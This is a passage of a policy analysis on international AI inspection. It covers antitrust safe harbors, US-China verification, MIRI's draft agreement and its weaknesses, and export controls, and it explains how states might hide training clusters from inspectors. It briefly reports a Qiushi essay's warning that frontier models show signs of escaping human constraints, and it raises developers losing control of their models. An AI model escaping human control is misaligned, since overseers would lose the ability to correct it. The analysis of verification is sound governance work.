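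The two agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to include safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidance would help companies share test methods, but it can't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The September suit was private, so even a favorable letter from the government might not have prevented it.

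Congress could let companies share reports of dangerous model behavior without antitrust liability, instead of protecting a general slowdown. Prices and release dates would stay under ordinary antitrust law. A 2015 law already gives similar protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, and the June draft would have extended that law through fiscal 2035.

### Developers outside the rules

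Inspection can also push customers toward uninspected models. The White House framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Suspensions can have the same effect abroad. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that the Fable ban gave other countries strong reasons to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

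Some displacement is tolerable. Suppose inspection reduces serious incidents from 10 to 5 per billion uses, and uninspected models cause 20. If a share *x* of use moves to uninspected models, the new rate is:

5 × (1 − x) + 20 × x

This stays below 10 as long as less than a third of use moves. A 30-day review alone probably wouldn't move that many customers if the inspected models stayed two months ahead, but a long or unpredictable review might.

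A government can limit displacement by making inspection a condition of selling in its market, wherever the developer is based. The EU already regulates models this way. A foreign developer that earns $2 billion a year in a market would probably pay $40 million for inspection to stay there. One that earns $20 million there would leave, so small countries would do better to accept reports from inspectors in other countries.

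Open-weight models are harder to exclude because anyone can download them for free. But most businesses rent a model from a cloud company or buy a product built on it, and a government can require those sellers to offer only assessed versions. Ten cloud companies could split the cost of one assessment, paying $4 million each, and compare hashes to confirm that they all host the same file. Without the developer's cooperation, though, the assessors could test the model but not read its training records.

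People who run a model on their own chips would escape such a rule. A foreign developer that sells nothing and keeps its best model for its own research would also escape it, because it has no market access to lose. Inspectors could examine that developer only if its own government let them in.

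## Judging the effect on rivalry between states

A government that fears advanced AI may still refuse foreign inspectors. It has to weigh the danger of the technology against the danger of falling behind a rival, and inspection helps with that choice only if the rival accepts inspection too.

### Why a worried government may refuse

Military advantage is the most obvious reason for a state to refuse inspection. Armies and intelligence agencies may keep large numbers of AI chips in secret data centers, and Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, warns in *The Closing Window* that states may not let anyone track these chips. Barnett adds that a state expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored AI afterwards. Inspectors could also use their visits to spy, so even a government with no forbidden project has a reason to keep them out.

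Distrust makes honest declarations less useful. A state with no secret AI program can't prove this by showing the programs it has, because a secret one would be somewhere else. Barnett points out that closed military sites cause this problem whether or not they contain any AI research. A rival that can't look inside may assume they hide a secret program and start one of its own.

A state that accepts inspection when its rivals don't gives away information and gets no assurance in return. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly argues that countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Even equal terms can seem unfair. Most AI chips are in American data centers. Suppose the United States has 200 large sites and China has 50. If each country accepts 20 visits, inspectors see 10% of the American sites and 40% of the Chinese ones. If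 inspectors instead visit a fifth of the sites in each country, the United States hosts 40 visits and China hosts ten. Each government would probably prefer the rule that exposes more of the other's sites.

Finally, a government may doubt that anyone would punish a cheater. Barnett thinks that an agreement probably needs a credible threat, in extreme cases a military one, and that leaders might be unwilling to make it. Barnett answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is only partly convincing, because giving up a training run costs money, while attacking a nuclear power's data center could start a war.

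### The case for racing first

An agreement protects a country only if inspectors catch cheating in time. A country that is ahead doesn't have to rely on inspectors, because it controls its own lead but can't control whether its rival is honest. It can also pause to test a dangerous model, as long as the test takes less time than the rival needs to catch up. If it later wants an agreement, it can negotiate from a stronger position.

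In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The argument is strongest if the main danger is what a rival would do with AI, and much weaker if the main danger is that developers lose control of their own models, because being built first would not make an uncontrollable American model any safer. The American lead may also be too short to help. MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

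### The case for mutual inspection

Mutual inspection could give both countries more time than one country's lead can. If each can see that the other has stopped, neither has to start again when the lead runs out. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let the two countries control the pace of AI development without naively trusting each other. Controlling the pace doesn't have to mean a ban, and Barnett notes that slowing development or requiring certain safety techniques would need largely the same monitoring as a ban.

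Under the START I nuclear treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. This is good evidence that rivals can accept inspectors. It is weaker evidence that AI inspectors would catch enough, because a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, while one hidden training run might greatly change the balance between rivals.

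The choice between racing and inspection depends partly on how long the safety work will take. If it takes six months, a country with a six-month lead could do the work alone. MIRI's researchers think it could take decades, and no country is likely to have a lead that long.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. Its authors describe six stages as one possible path:

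1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and data centers once a year in confidence, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
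4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. Countries build it using the solutions they have found.

In the fourth stage, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add members. A technical body would do the daily work. Members would move all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared data centers, where inspectors would monitor them.

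Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, reduce the compute it needs, or improve AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

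Suppose the United States suspects another member of hiding a cluster and files a complaint. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is poor, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

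If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offending country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression.

### Where the draft is weakest

This procedure could work against a smaller country, but it fails when the suspect is China or the United States. The Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, the closest equivalent would be to hold the inspection unless both members objected.

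The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If Parshall's estimate of how many American sites could hide a small cluster is right, 20 random visits would have only about a 1% chance of finding part of a dispersed run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectors would need very good intelligence about where to look.

The consensus rule seems to cover findings of violation too. If China vetoed a finding against itself, the United States could respond only with its own sanctions or force. The drafters cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep a promise not to treat an air strike on its data centers as aggression.

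Other weak points concern particular places and decisions:

- **Military data centers:** The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. Its authors admit that members may see this as unfair, and a cheater would naturally choose such a site.
- **Taiwan:** Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Chip factories would be a harder case, because both countries want what they produce.
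- **Withdrawal:** A country that leaves has to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. A country that left in order to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. The authors mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses.

The draft's most outdated assumption is that people can safely go on running existing models. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much, but models now do part of the research at leading developers. If existing models can speed up AI research, inspectors have to monitor what people use them for, which is much harder than limiting training.

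The biggest assumption is that both governments would want such an agreement. The paper concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and it lists what members would give up, including useful AI capabilities and, for the United States, its technological lead.

### Narrower agreements

Harack and colleagues examined separate kinds of agreement instead of a single plan to stop superintelligence. They judged in 2025 how well states could verify each one:

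| Agreement | If states began at once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Verifiable, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Verifiable, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | Not verifiable | Perhaps verifiable |
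| Regulate computing in data centers | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could verify immediately restrict them least. Rules on data centers would do more to slow a race, but verifying them would require new equipment and a neutral data center that can test secret records without showing them to either side. A 2025 estimate puts this work at five years from when governments start a serious effort, so delaying that effort also delays verification.

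A data center agreement could still be much narrower than MIRI's. For example, two countries could agree to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and let inspectors check the reports, without banning any research. Harack and colleagues suggest that negotiators could choose how long after an activity to check it. A six-month delay would make the information less sensitive but give a cheater six more months before anyone noticed.

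### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged safeguards on AI, while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

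The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither mentions inspection. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

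About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The dialogue apparently went ahead anyway, since Bessent said in November that it had begun, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

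Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The leaders also discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Inspectors could not check a limit on superintelligence without a definition. The leaders' public positions had barely moved since September. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

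The most specific result was an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent described it on television the next day, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Outside observers cannot tell from a missile whether a person or an AI system decided to launch it, and the understanding belongs to the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify.

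As of early December 2026, no published text between the United States and China provides for inspecting AI. The two countries have set up the communication channel that belongs to the second stage of MIRI's sequence, but they have not finished the first stage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Chinese officials seem to be taking the danger more seriously. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder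 to argue that Beijing doesn't care about loss of control. But it doesn't offer to admit inspectors, and a skeptic in Washington might see it as an attempt to slow the country that is ahead.

### Export controls as leverage and as a grievance

Restrictions on chip exports give the United States something to bargain with. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. China has consistently wanted to reopen discussion of export controls, but Stanciuc reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks excluded them.

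In one possible bargain, the United States would license better chips for Chinese data centers that accept inspection. Inspectors would know from the first day where those chips were, and China would risk losing its supply if it expelled the inspectors. MIRI's draft creates a similar incentive by allowing only members to own large clusters or the factories that make AI chips.

This leverage will probably shrink. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Chips made in China would not appear in American companies' sales records, so restrictions that push China to make more of them could leave inspectors with more chips to find. Controls on chipmaking machines are better for inspection. Barnett recommends them because they keep production in a few factories that inspectors could watch.

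The controls also add to distrust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them again, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But Chinese officials may see the controls as an attempt to keep their country behind, and may suspect that inspectors would help enforce them.

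An honest Chinese declaration of AI chips would have to include smuggled ones, and the United States could use their serial numbers to find the smugglers and close their routes. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for all chips declared by a certain date. This would reward past smuggling, but it would give inspectors a much more accurate count.

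### Does delay make restraint harder?

In *The Closing Window*, which came out in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide that they want to. The paper rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse, including these:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| States refuse verification | Chips spread too widely to track | Better algorithms |
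| States are unwilling to enforce the rules | Training across many small sites becomes practical | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| AI companies gain political influence | Society comes to depend on AI | Someone releases such a model |

The political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A new leader could agree within weeks to admit inspectors, but nobody can withdraw a better training method once it is widely known. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a year.

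A dangerous model would be especially hard to deal with once it existed, because a few chips might be enough to run it. Nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy, so even a country that had done so could not reassure its rivals.

Barnett also warns that governments may not recognize a point of no return until they have passed it. The paper therefore recommends acting early, with steps such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

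The ratings are judgments, not measurements, and Barnett works for an organization that already wants to halt the development of superintelligence. But the argument doesn't depend on wanting a halt. A government that sees only a small chance of ever needing to restrain AI can still benefit from keeping the option, if that means giving up little. The same reasoning gives much less support to a full ban now, because a ban would mean giving up a lot.

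### Could asking too early do harm?

People who prefer small steps can reply that demanding inspections now might prevent the agreements that are currently achievable. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today. If Washington had refused to set up the incident channel unless American inspectors could enter Chinese military data centers, the channel would probably not exist.

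Suppose a channel is worth 10 and has a 90% chance of acceptance when offered alone. A package that adds inspections is worth 40 but has only a 10% chance. The channel is then worth 9 on average and the package 4. The package is the better offer only if its chance of acceptance is above 22.5%. A government that expects delay to do serious damage would value inspections more highly and might accept worse odds.

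Small agreements may make leaders less interested in inspection. A hotline, for example, may make them feel safer without giving them any way to check what the other side is doing. Negotiators could guard against this by setting a date to discuss verification, as long as the hotline stays open whatever the outcome of those talks.

Governments can also prepare for inspection before they demand it. The United States could record the serial numbers of new chips and pay for tests of monitoring equipment without asking China. The two countries could then use their dialogue to exchange a small amount of information that each can check from a distance. Barnett suggests sharing the locations of major AI data centers. Satellites can already find most of the largest ones, so an honest list would reveal little. If one country's list left out a site that the other's analysts had already found, the analysts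 would learn something about the first country's honesty without an on-site inspection.
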